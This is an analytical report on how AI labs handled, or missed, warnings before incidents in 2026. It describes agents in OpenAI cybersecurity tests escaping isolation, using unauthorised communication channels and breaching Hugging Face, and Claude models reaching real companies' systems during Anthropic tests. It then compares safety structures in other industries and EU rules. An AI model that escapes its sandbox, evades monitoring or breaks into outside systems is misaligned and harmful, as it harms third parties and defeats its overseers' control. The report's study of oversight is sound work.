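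Thiokol's engineers had a similar difficulty. They had seen worse damage after an unusually cold launch, but they could not quantify the risk well enough to satisfy NASA's managers. In both cases, the burden of proof fell mainly on the people with doubts rather than on those with good scores or long experience on their side.

OpenAI announced that it would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates.

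The rule on blocking launches was the most important of these because it addressed the actual mistake. Testers' judgement might catch a fault that nobody has named yet, while a test for sycophancy will catch only sycophancy. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or who would decide whether an objection was serious enough. The rules also covered only launches, and the company's next major failure happened during testing.

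### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, communicated without permission and broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face. Staff had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what staff noticed and did.

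In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI has not named the team or disclosed whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. The on-call staff traced it to a test of hacking ability and found the agents' communication channel. They advised that the test did not need to stop.

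Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service and it failed. Staff investigated the next day and found the service had been seriously compromised. They took it offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses closed. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the communication channel or what the agents' use of it meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

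So the on-call staff had found the channel eight days before the leaders, who didn't know about it, handled an incident. This looks like structural secrecy. OpenAI observes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which suggests how the information could have been lost. A security engineer who finds a compromised service will ask how the intruder got in and close the hole. An alignment researcher would also ask why the model was trying to get in and whether it would look for another way. Anyone who had seen the May observation, the June alert and the July compromise together would have had good reason to ask both questions before restarting the tests.

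A critic quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argued that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the service and still failed to add enough monitoring to detect further attempts. This criticism is fair even if the leaders did not know about the channel, because the compromise they did know about was serious. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that its staff used for coding, but it did not run those monitors on these tests.

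The decision on 27 June is harder to classify. The staff had found real misbehaviour, so the information was not lost at that point, but they may have given it too little weight. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Someone who has investigated several such alerts and found a test behind each one could easily start to close the next on the grounds that "it's only the test". That would be normalisation of deviance, but there is no direct evidence that it happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had published essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have had a better reason that OpenAI has not disclosed, or they may have believed they lacked the authority to stop the test.

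The warning about poor monitoring that two employees emailed to executives months before the attack is a clearer case. It was specific and reached people with the power to act, but they put the release dates first. According to Frenkel and colleagues, OpenAI added no security measures in response. They also report that employees who asked about weaknesses in the software used for day-to-day safety found that managers dismissed their questions or acted too slowly. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Those channels don't answer the complaint, because the two employees had already reached executives.

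### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Nobody at Anthropic seems to have raised a warning. The company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in an outside company's environment and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that internet access was available because of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

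The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search for others, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, when it saw signs of possible internet access. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents. It told its partner, Irregular, and the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

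The test records already contained evidence of the incidents. In one test, Claude concluded partway through that it had broken into a real system unconnected to the exercise, and stopped. Anyone who read that record in April would have had good reason to check the network. But the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. For most evaluations, Anthropic had been checking only a sample of the records, and a small sample would probably have missed all six. Reading a random 1% of these runs would have given about a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶). Reading 10% would have raised the chance to 47%, and reading half to 98%. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were, and these figures also assume that the reader would have recognised the problem.

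Information was lost here too, this time between two companies. One ran the tests and the other supplied the environment, and each could have believed that the other had checked the internet connection. An agreement naming one person responsible for checking it would have removed that possibility.

Anthropic now accepts responsibility for preventing a repeat. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (2026) quotes it as approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was not claiming that it alone had caused the incidents, and in its August follow-up it still attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". A developer can share the blame for a mistake with a contractor and still take full responsibility for checking the environment next time. This is sensible because the developer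 knows what its model can do and decides when to run it without safeguards.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports this, since Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic acted faster on that announcement than OpenAI had acted on its own staff's observations. A public warning from a competitor was hard to ignore, and it was specific enough for Anthropic to know what to search for.

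Better monitoring would not solve the whole problem. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise to check whether a model will stop when it can succeed only by breaking the rules.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who saw the problem | Whom they told | Who could act | Reason for continuing |
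|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, May 2024 | Testers | Others in the company; exact recipients unclear | The leaders who set the launch date | The launch date, by employees' account |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | The people deciding on the launch | The same people | Good test scores and users' approval |
| Emails about monitoring, before July 2026 | Two OpenAI employees | Senior executives | The same executives | Release dates |
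| OpenAI, late May 2026 | An internal team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, 27 June 2026 | On-call staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Staff advised that stopping was not required; OpenAI gave no further reason |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July 2026 | Incident responders | Leaders handling the incident | Probably those leaders | Repairs to the compromised service |
| Anthropic, April–July 2026 | Nobody, as far as Anthropic has disclosed | Nobody | Anthropic and its partner | Nobody had recognised a problem |

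Executives received a warning in at least two of these cases, so better reporting alone would not have been enough. Schedule pressure appears in both cases that employees described to reporters, but not in OpenAI's own accounts of the flattery update or the Hugging Face incident. Companies may be reluctant to admit that a deadline influenced them, and employees who talk to reporters may be unusually critical of management. OpenAI's internal messages from June would be better evidence than either kind of account.

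Outside investigators have not filled the gaps for May and June. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, noted that OpenAI let three researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days and limited what they could examine. Jackson and Ford give the dates as 26 June to 13 July, while METR says the work focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, in a text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Either way, the late May observation was out of scope, and most of the effort went into the period after the tests had resumed. The researchers were also studying why the models behaved as they did, not why the staff let the tests continue.

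### What people could have known at the time

Anyone who knows how these cases ended will find the warnings clearer than they were at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events and told some of them what had happened next. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

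Accounts of the Hugging Face incident show how easily claims can become stronger in hindsight. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A headline in The Next Web went further: *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI had only discussed an earlier response, which might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet three days later. A similar repair in June might have failed the same way.

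Acting in May may also have helped more than acting in July. The model that did most of the damage was still in training while agents had unauthorised internet access and a way to communicate, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for going outside their limits. If staff had stopped those runs and fixed the environments, the model might have learned less of this behaviour. Nobody can be sure, because OpenAI has not retrained the model without those flaws.

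It is fairer to judge the June decision by comparing the cost of stopping with the risk as it looked then. Suppose, using invented figures, that halting the test for a few days would have cost $200,000 in idle chips and delay, and that a break-in at another company could do $50 million of damage. Stopping would have been worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was more than 0.4%. The staff could have thought the risk was at least that high without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, because they had already found agents ignoring their limits during a test of hacking ability. Pausing one test usually costs little compared with the possible damage, so the decision looks doubtful even without hindsight.

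Whether OpenAI should have stopped the flattery update is harder to judge. Expert testers said that something felt off, which was a good reason to stop it if they rarely say so, but a weak one if they say so about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' doubts before each launch and checking later which were right, but it has not published such a record.

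The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters and investigators look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and few people hear about a warning that led to a quiet delay. OpenAI's restrictions on work with Astra show that evidence of danger can change a decision, and Frenkel and colleagues report that researchers' concerns led the company to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The known failures can therefore show how labs come to ignore warnings, but not how often they do.

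### Which remedies fit which failures

OpenAI's new alert system works best for information that would otherwise stay within one team. It pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. They can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the new rule, on-call staff would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Explaining where the activity came from would not be enough, because the activity was real. OpenAI should say so explicitly, or a tired engineer might reasonably mark an alert as false because a hacking test had caused it. OpenAI also describes the pause as something it expects of staff, so a manager could argue for an exception.

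OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been valuable, but the company had improved the monitors in its retrospective review using what it learned from studying the incident closely, and an attack is much easier to find when you know what it looked like. The alert would also have come more than six weeks after an internal team first noticed the behaviour, and faster alerts do little when people have already been warned.

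False alarms could gradually weaken the rule. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agent jobs a day, the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, and a serious violation happens once every ten days. Staff would deal with about 100 false alarms for every real one. If each took the full 30 minutes, they would spend 50 hours on false alarms, often at night. They would start to expect the next alert to be false, which is how deviance becomes normal. Anthropic's reviewers had already dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments. A lab could guard against this by having someone from another team re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts each week, and by adding a few staged alerts to see whether responders catch them.

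Each alert also covers a single event, whereas OpenAI's warnings came over six weeks. Connecting them requires a shared record of incidents, organised by testing environment and model, which staff must read before restarting anything. On 6 July, a search for the affected service would have brought up the alert of 27 June and perhaps the observation from May. OpenAI plans to set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can approve a restart. The rule on restarts matters most here, because OpenAI interrupted its tests in July but restarted them too soon. Whoever approves a restart should have to write down what caused the problem and why it won't happen again. Merging the safety and research organisations in July would not have created a shared incident record, and the incident responders who needed one worked in security.

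A shared record helps only if reports reach it. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose ChatGPT users' private conversations. According to Frenkel and colleagues, the report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until one of the researchers contacted the company's head of security and friends who worked there. Well-connected employees can get round a slow reporting system this way, but a new engineer who notices something odd may not know whom to message.

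Staff who lack authority need a right to stop work. Factories and building sites often let any worker halt a dangerous job, and require someone more senior to approve restarting it. Labs can do the same for tests and training runs. For this to work, the shutdown equipment must function and someone must notice the problem. According to Tom's Hardware, David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" had failed to stop an agent. In September, OpenAI's review of past activity found more cases of unauthorised internet access that its systems had missed.

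Giving every tester the right to stop a product launch would be harder, because launches affect many more people and almost every model has some fault that a tester could object to. A lab could instead set a minimum testing period in advance that starts when testers receive the finished model. If the model arrived a week late, the launch would move back a week unless a senior executive signed a written exception. This would have helped GPT-4o's testers in 2024, who lacked time more than evidence. It would not have helped with the flattery update, because more days of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores.

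None of these measures would have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives much, because an alert or a shared record would only have given the executives the same warning again. The employees needed someone outside the chain of command who could question the decision, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under a simple rule, whenever an executive rejected a written safety warning, the committee would receive the warning and the reason for rejecting it within a few days. Executives could still decide that a warning was wrong, and often they would be right. But they would know that someone else would read their reason, and "we have to release on time" would be hard to defend.

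## What do other high-risk industries show about independent safety functions?

Experience in other industries suggests that independent checkers can reduce risk, but putting them in a separate team, or even a separate company, is not enough. It also matters who pays them, who has to listen to them, and how well they understand the work. The best evidence comes from banks and factories, and two well-known failures come from spaceflight and aviation.

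### The three-lines model

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the three-lines model. Operating managers are responsible for the risks in the work they run, so a bank's head of lending answers for its bad loans. A separate group, usually risk management and compliance staff, advises those managers and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

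The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a well-known version in 2013, called "three lines of defense". IIA (2020) updated the model and dropped "of defense" from the name. In the update, the IIA also accepted that the distinction between the lines can be blurry, according to Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*.

Risk managers work for the chief executive, who can overrule them. Internal auditors have more protection because they answer to the board. Their reports also help the directors, many of whom work part-time and would otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

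Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who could fill each role at an AI developer.

| Role | Who would fill it at an AI lab | Example question about a model that may be good at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | Research leads, and above them the chief technology officer or chief scientist | Have we reduced the risk enough to continue? |
| Advise and challenge | Risk management and legal staff, with a chief risk officer in charge | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out the model's skills? |
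| Check both and report to the board | Internal audit, which most research labs would have to create | Did the risk staff see the full test records, and did anyone overrule them? |

Schuett was wary of giving the role of challenger to a lab's existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, noting that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. Anthropic took roughly the opposite approach when it made its Alignment Stress Testing team a second line of defence.

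The model could help a lab find risks that nobody is managing. Before Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests in April 2026, for example, an internal auditor could have asked who was responsible for keeping the test environment off the internet. If Anthropic and its evaluation partner had each named the other, the auditor would have found the gap without knowing anything about language models.

### How three lines can blur responsibility

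Critics argue that the model gives companies a false sense of security. Schuett quotes two of them, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". An engineer may take less care because the risk team will review the work, while the risk team assumes the engineer would have mentioned anything serious.

The checks may also depend on one another. Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of serious problems. If the misses are unrelated, one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the risk team and the auditors both rely on the engineers' test report, a mistake in it could get past everyone, and the lab might miss close to one problem in ten. Schuett cites Zhivitskaya's finding that risk staff may not realise they see only what operating managers choose to show them.

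Schuett also cites a list of past failures from Arndorfer and Minto's study of financial institutions. Companies rewarded risk-takers for profit. Risk staff worked so closely with them that they began to share their attitudes, and often lacked the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depended on the individuals who did it.

There is surprisingly little evidence that such a popular model works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it, but Schuett could not find a single high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He still thought AI companies should consider it, mainly because they had nobody whose job was to find out whether their risk management worked. He accepted, however, that the result would depend heavily on how a company implemented it.

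### Risk officers at US banks

The evidence is better on one part of the model, the strength of the group that challenges risk-takers. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together these companies held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored each company every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent member of the board committee responsible for risk had experience in banking or finance, and whether that committee met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli combined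 all six into an index with principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues also used to score the capability of AI models.

Relative pay is a rough measure of power, but it is more informative than a job title. By 2008 every company in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. This loss averaged 4.7%. When a company's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That would reduce the average loss from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The improvement is modest, and tail risk measures losses to shareholders, whereas the worst accidents at an AI lab could mostly harm other people.

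Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the biggest banks' unusually large holdings.

A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer, even if the officer made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution. But a bank could still become more cautious, cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To account for this, they also predicted the strength of each bank's risk management from 2001 onwards using the average change at other banks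 of similar size from 1998 to 2000, when many banks strengthened their risk management after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. Those changes should have affected the bank's later risk only through its own risk management.

The link between stronger risk management and lower tail risk held up in this analysis, which is some evidence of cause and effect. But banks of similar size may resemble each other in ways the researchers could not measure. The peers' changes were also only a moderately good predictor. For the longer period, they scored 9.24 on the usual statistical test, where economists often look for at least 10. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations mattered, and claimed only that changes in caution could not account for the whole result.

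The study could not identify a single feature of risk management that accounted for the lower risk. In the crisis years, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better oversight by the board committee, not with the risk officer's relative pay. In comparisons of each bank with itself over the longer period, neither factor alone had a statistically significant effect. A lab therefore can't infer from this study that giving its head of safety a large raise would make its models safer.

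The study also gives a reason to doubt that companies learn from bad experiences. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management afterward more than other banks did.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment with outside auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator, which required highly polluting factories to have an audit every year. The regulator certified the auditors and did not let an audit firm work for the same factory more than three years in a row, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

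This system produced very poor information. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but independent engineers took new measurements and found that 59% were over it. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors had probably made up their readings.

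The experiment covered 473 factories for two years. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed four things about their audits:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits, or back-checks.
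- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings agreed more closely with the back-checks.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

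The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Some of this came from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where it exceeded a limit by more than ten times, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over.

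Honest reporting therefore helped most where someone was likely to act on it. At an AI lab, a tester's honest report could change little if executives can ignore it without consequences.

The experiment tested financial independence together with checks on the auditors' own work. It did not test the value of a separate organisation, because all the auditors already worked for separate firms, or the value of expertise, because auditors in both groups had the same certification. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but no group received the other changes without the bonus that year.

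AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators. Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR relies on the developer for access, and could lose access to the next model after a critical review. Under a closer copy of the Gujarat scheme, an outside body would assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have another group repeat a random fifth of their tests. An evaluator who skewed five results would then have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8⁵). A lab has to pay its internal testers, but it could let a board committee set their pay and have another team repeat some of their work.

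### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing all seven people on board, after insulating foam damaged it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident as much to NASA's culture and structure as to the foam. In its first briefings, NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision.

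After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It called for central funding, but NASA had still not introduced this when the space shuttle Columbia was destroyed in 2003.

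This kind of dependence can influence people even if no one threatens them. Suppose the Shuttle programme pays for ten safety engineers. If they demand a test that costs $20 million and delays a launch, they know the programme will have less money the following year, and that the same budget funds their jobs.

NASA also lost much of its ability to check the work. In 1996 it began handing more responsibility for the Shuttle to a single contractor and dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and less experienced ones took over some of the management. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to a launch, with NASA and the contractor holding the others. The investigation board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should have the power to stop flight preparations.

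The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to depart from them, according to the board's summary as published by Spaceflight Now. Someone without a launch schedule to meet would then decide whether to allow an exception. The board expected resistance inside NASA. The agency later created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which runs independent tests and analysis, and gave senior engineers technical authority separate from that of programme managers.

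The Shuttle flew 22 more times without losing another crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had previously lost two crews in 113 flights, and even at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more flights safely. A lab that reorganised after a rare disaster would find it just as hard to tell whether the change had helped.

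### Boeing's certification staff

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe. It lets some of the manufacturers' employees do part of this work because it doesn't have enough staff to check everything and the manufacturers know their aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing paid them.

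Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also found that some of these employees had not passed important safety information to the FAA. The survey shows that Boeing had evidence of a conflict between the employees' duties to the FAA and to the company two years before the first crash, though it doesn't prove that pressure caused the mistakes on the 737 MAX.

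In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could do certification work on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with that work. Boeing also reorganised its certification unit to protect the unit's members. In 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the reorganisation had helped, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

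An internal tester at an AI lab is in a similar position, but usually has no formal duty to represent anyone outside the company. The Boeing case suggests that changing the tester's reporting line would help less if the launch team's managers still had a say in the tester's pay.

### How far AI labs can copy these industries

AI labs don't have standards as clear as Gujarat's, where the legal limit for the air pollutant above was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If an auditor there reported 140 and an engineer measured 300 a few days later, the regulator had good reason to suspect the auditor. Two honest testers of the same AI model could disagree widely, because a single rule about how to count cheating can change a result enormously, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Labs would need to agree on scoring and elicitation rules before a repeated test could show that someone had misreported a result.

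AI labs also lack the data that made the bank study possible. Ellul and Yerramilli had share prices for dozens of companies over 15 years, including a crisis that revealed which ones had taken too much risk. There are only a few leading AI labs, and outsiders learn about many incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. Researchers could measure how often a second team gets a different test result, or how long a lab takes to fix a known weakness, but neither measure would show directly whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

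Expertise is also scarce. Gujarat's regulator could call on engineering colleges experienced in measuring pollution, but few people outside the large AI labs know how to get the best performance out of an advanced model, and the labs compete to hire them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) also predicts that few AI companies will have the expertise to create a risk management system on their own.

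Speed is another difference. Gujarat's auditors visited each factory three times a year, and the typical back-check came ten days after a visit. A check that comes ten days later can't stop a training run as it goes wrong, but it could show that someone had been approving runs carelessly. Internal audit is therefore better suited to checking a lab's procedures than to making urgent decisions. Even those checks have to be prompt, since Schuett notes that people in other industries often think internal audit intervenes too late.

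Checking is easier for AI labs in one respect, because a lab can save the exact version of a model, along with the test software and records, while a factory's emissions can change between the audit and the back-check. Another team could then repeat the test under the same conditions, or change one thing, such as the scaffold, to see whether it affects the result.

### Reviewers without technical knowledge

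Independent review can become a formality if the reviewers don't understand the work. A lab could give the power to block releases to lawyers and risk managers who report to the board. The capability team might then send them results from a large set of hacking tasks that put a model clearly below the danger threshold. If the score was low only because of a poor scaffold, the reviewers might check the calculation and approve the release because they didn't know to ask for a better one.

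Even if the reviewers had doubts, they would have to explain what was wrong with the test, and the people best able to help them would be the ones waiting for approval. After losing a few of these arguments, they might start objecting only to missing paperwork. Engineers could still cite their approval as proof of an independent check, and directors might ask fewer questions of their own. The lab could then be worse off than if it had no reviewers, because without them everyone would at least know that nobody had checked.

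The other industries give this argument some support. Arndorfer and Minto found that lack of skill was one of the failures among risk staff in finance. NASA's safety system grew weaker as the agency lost engineers who could judge a contractor's work. The FAA had only a few dozen people overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In the bank study, experience in banking or finance raised a bank's index score, as did having a committee.

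But technical knowledge without independence has also failed. The Thiokol engineers who warned about Challenger understood the seals better than the managers who overruled them, and the Boeing employees knew the aircraft. Some checks also need little technical knowledge. An auditor with no background in AI could count the days testers had with the finished model, or check whether a written warning reached the board.

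A lab could therefore use experienced auditors from other industries to check its procedures, and engineers who have recently built models to challenge the technical evidence. It could move these engineers from model development to the risk team for two or three years and have a board committee set their pay during that time. Engineers who expected to return to their old manager would still have a reason to be lenient, so the lab should guarantee them a job in a different group afterwards. The lab would lose some of its best model builders during the rotation, and their former managers would probably want them back before the next large training run.

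## What do laws and outside reviewers require of a lab's internal structure?

Most of the new laws require an AI company to describe how it manages risk and to follow that description. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further and specifies who should hold which responsibilities, but companies can choose whether to sign it. Outside reviewers see more of the labs' internal workings than they used to, mostly on terms the labs have agreed to.

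### The four roles in the EU Code

The Code's safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. It covers systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for that risk into four roles and gives an example of how to fill them.

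| Role | What it involves | Who fills it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and assessing risks | At least one executive who does not also run research or product development |
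| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether all this is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three-lines model banks use. The support role affects a lab's structure most. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, could own a risk but could not fill the support role, so OpenAI would need another executive for it, such as its chief compliance officer. Anthropic would have had the same problem with Jared Kaplan, who helped oversee model development while he was Responsible Scaling Officer. Either company may have named someone else in the fuller documents it gives to regulators.

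A signatory can depart from the model arrangement, but it would then have to show that its own division of responsibility suits its structure and its risks. A signatory that follows the whole arrangement is presumed to have divided responsibility properly.

The Code also requires management to make sure that people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks they handle. This requirement would have given OpenAI's Superalignment team a better argument when it struggled to get chips, but the Code sets no minimum share, so "enough" is open to dispute.

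Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include giving risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias, and running anonymous surveys about whether employees feel able to raise concerns. A company could promote a healthy culture in other ways.

Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. This duty is less noticeable but may prove more useful. For example, OpenAI did not say in its public announcements about Astra who decided that the safeguards were good enough for release, but the AI Office could ask.

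### What the Commission can enforce

The EU's AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack and theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 does not mention a risk committee or an independent risk executive.

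CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for meeting these duties. Companies can also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined. Meta still has the same legal duties as the others but has made no promise about the four roles.

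The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

So far the EU's AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's list of topics does not include who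 is responsible for risk inside each company.

On 6 November the Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices since the incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). To answer fully, the companies would probably have to explain who can now stop a test.

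The European Commission may open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected the proceedings to begin before the end of the year or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

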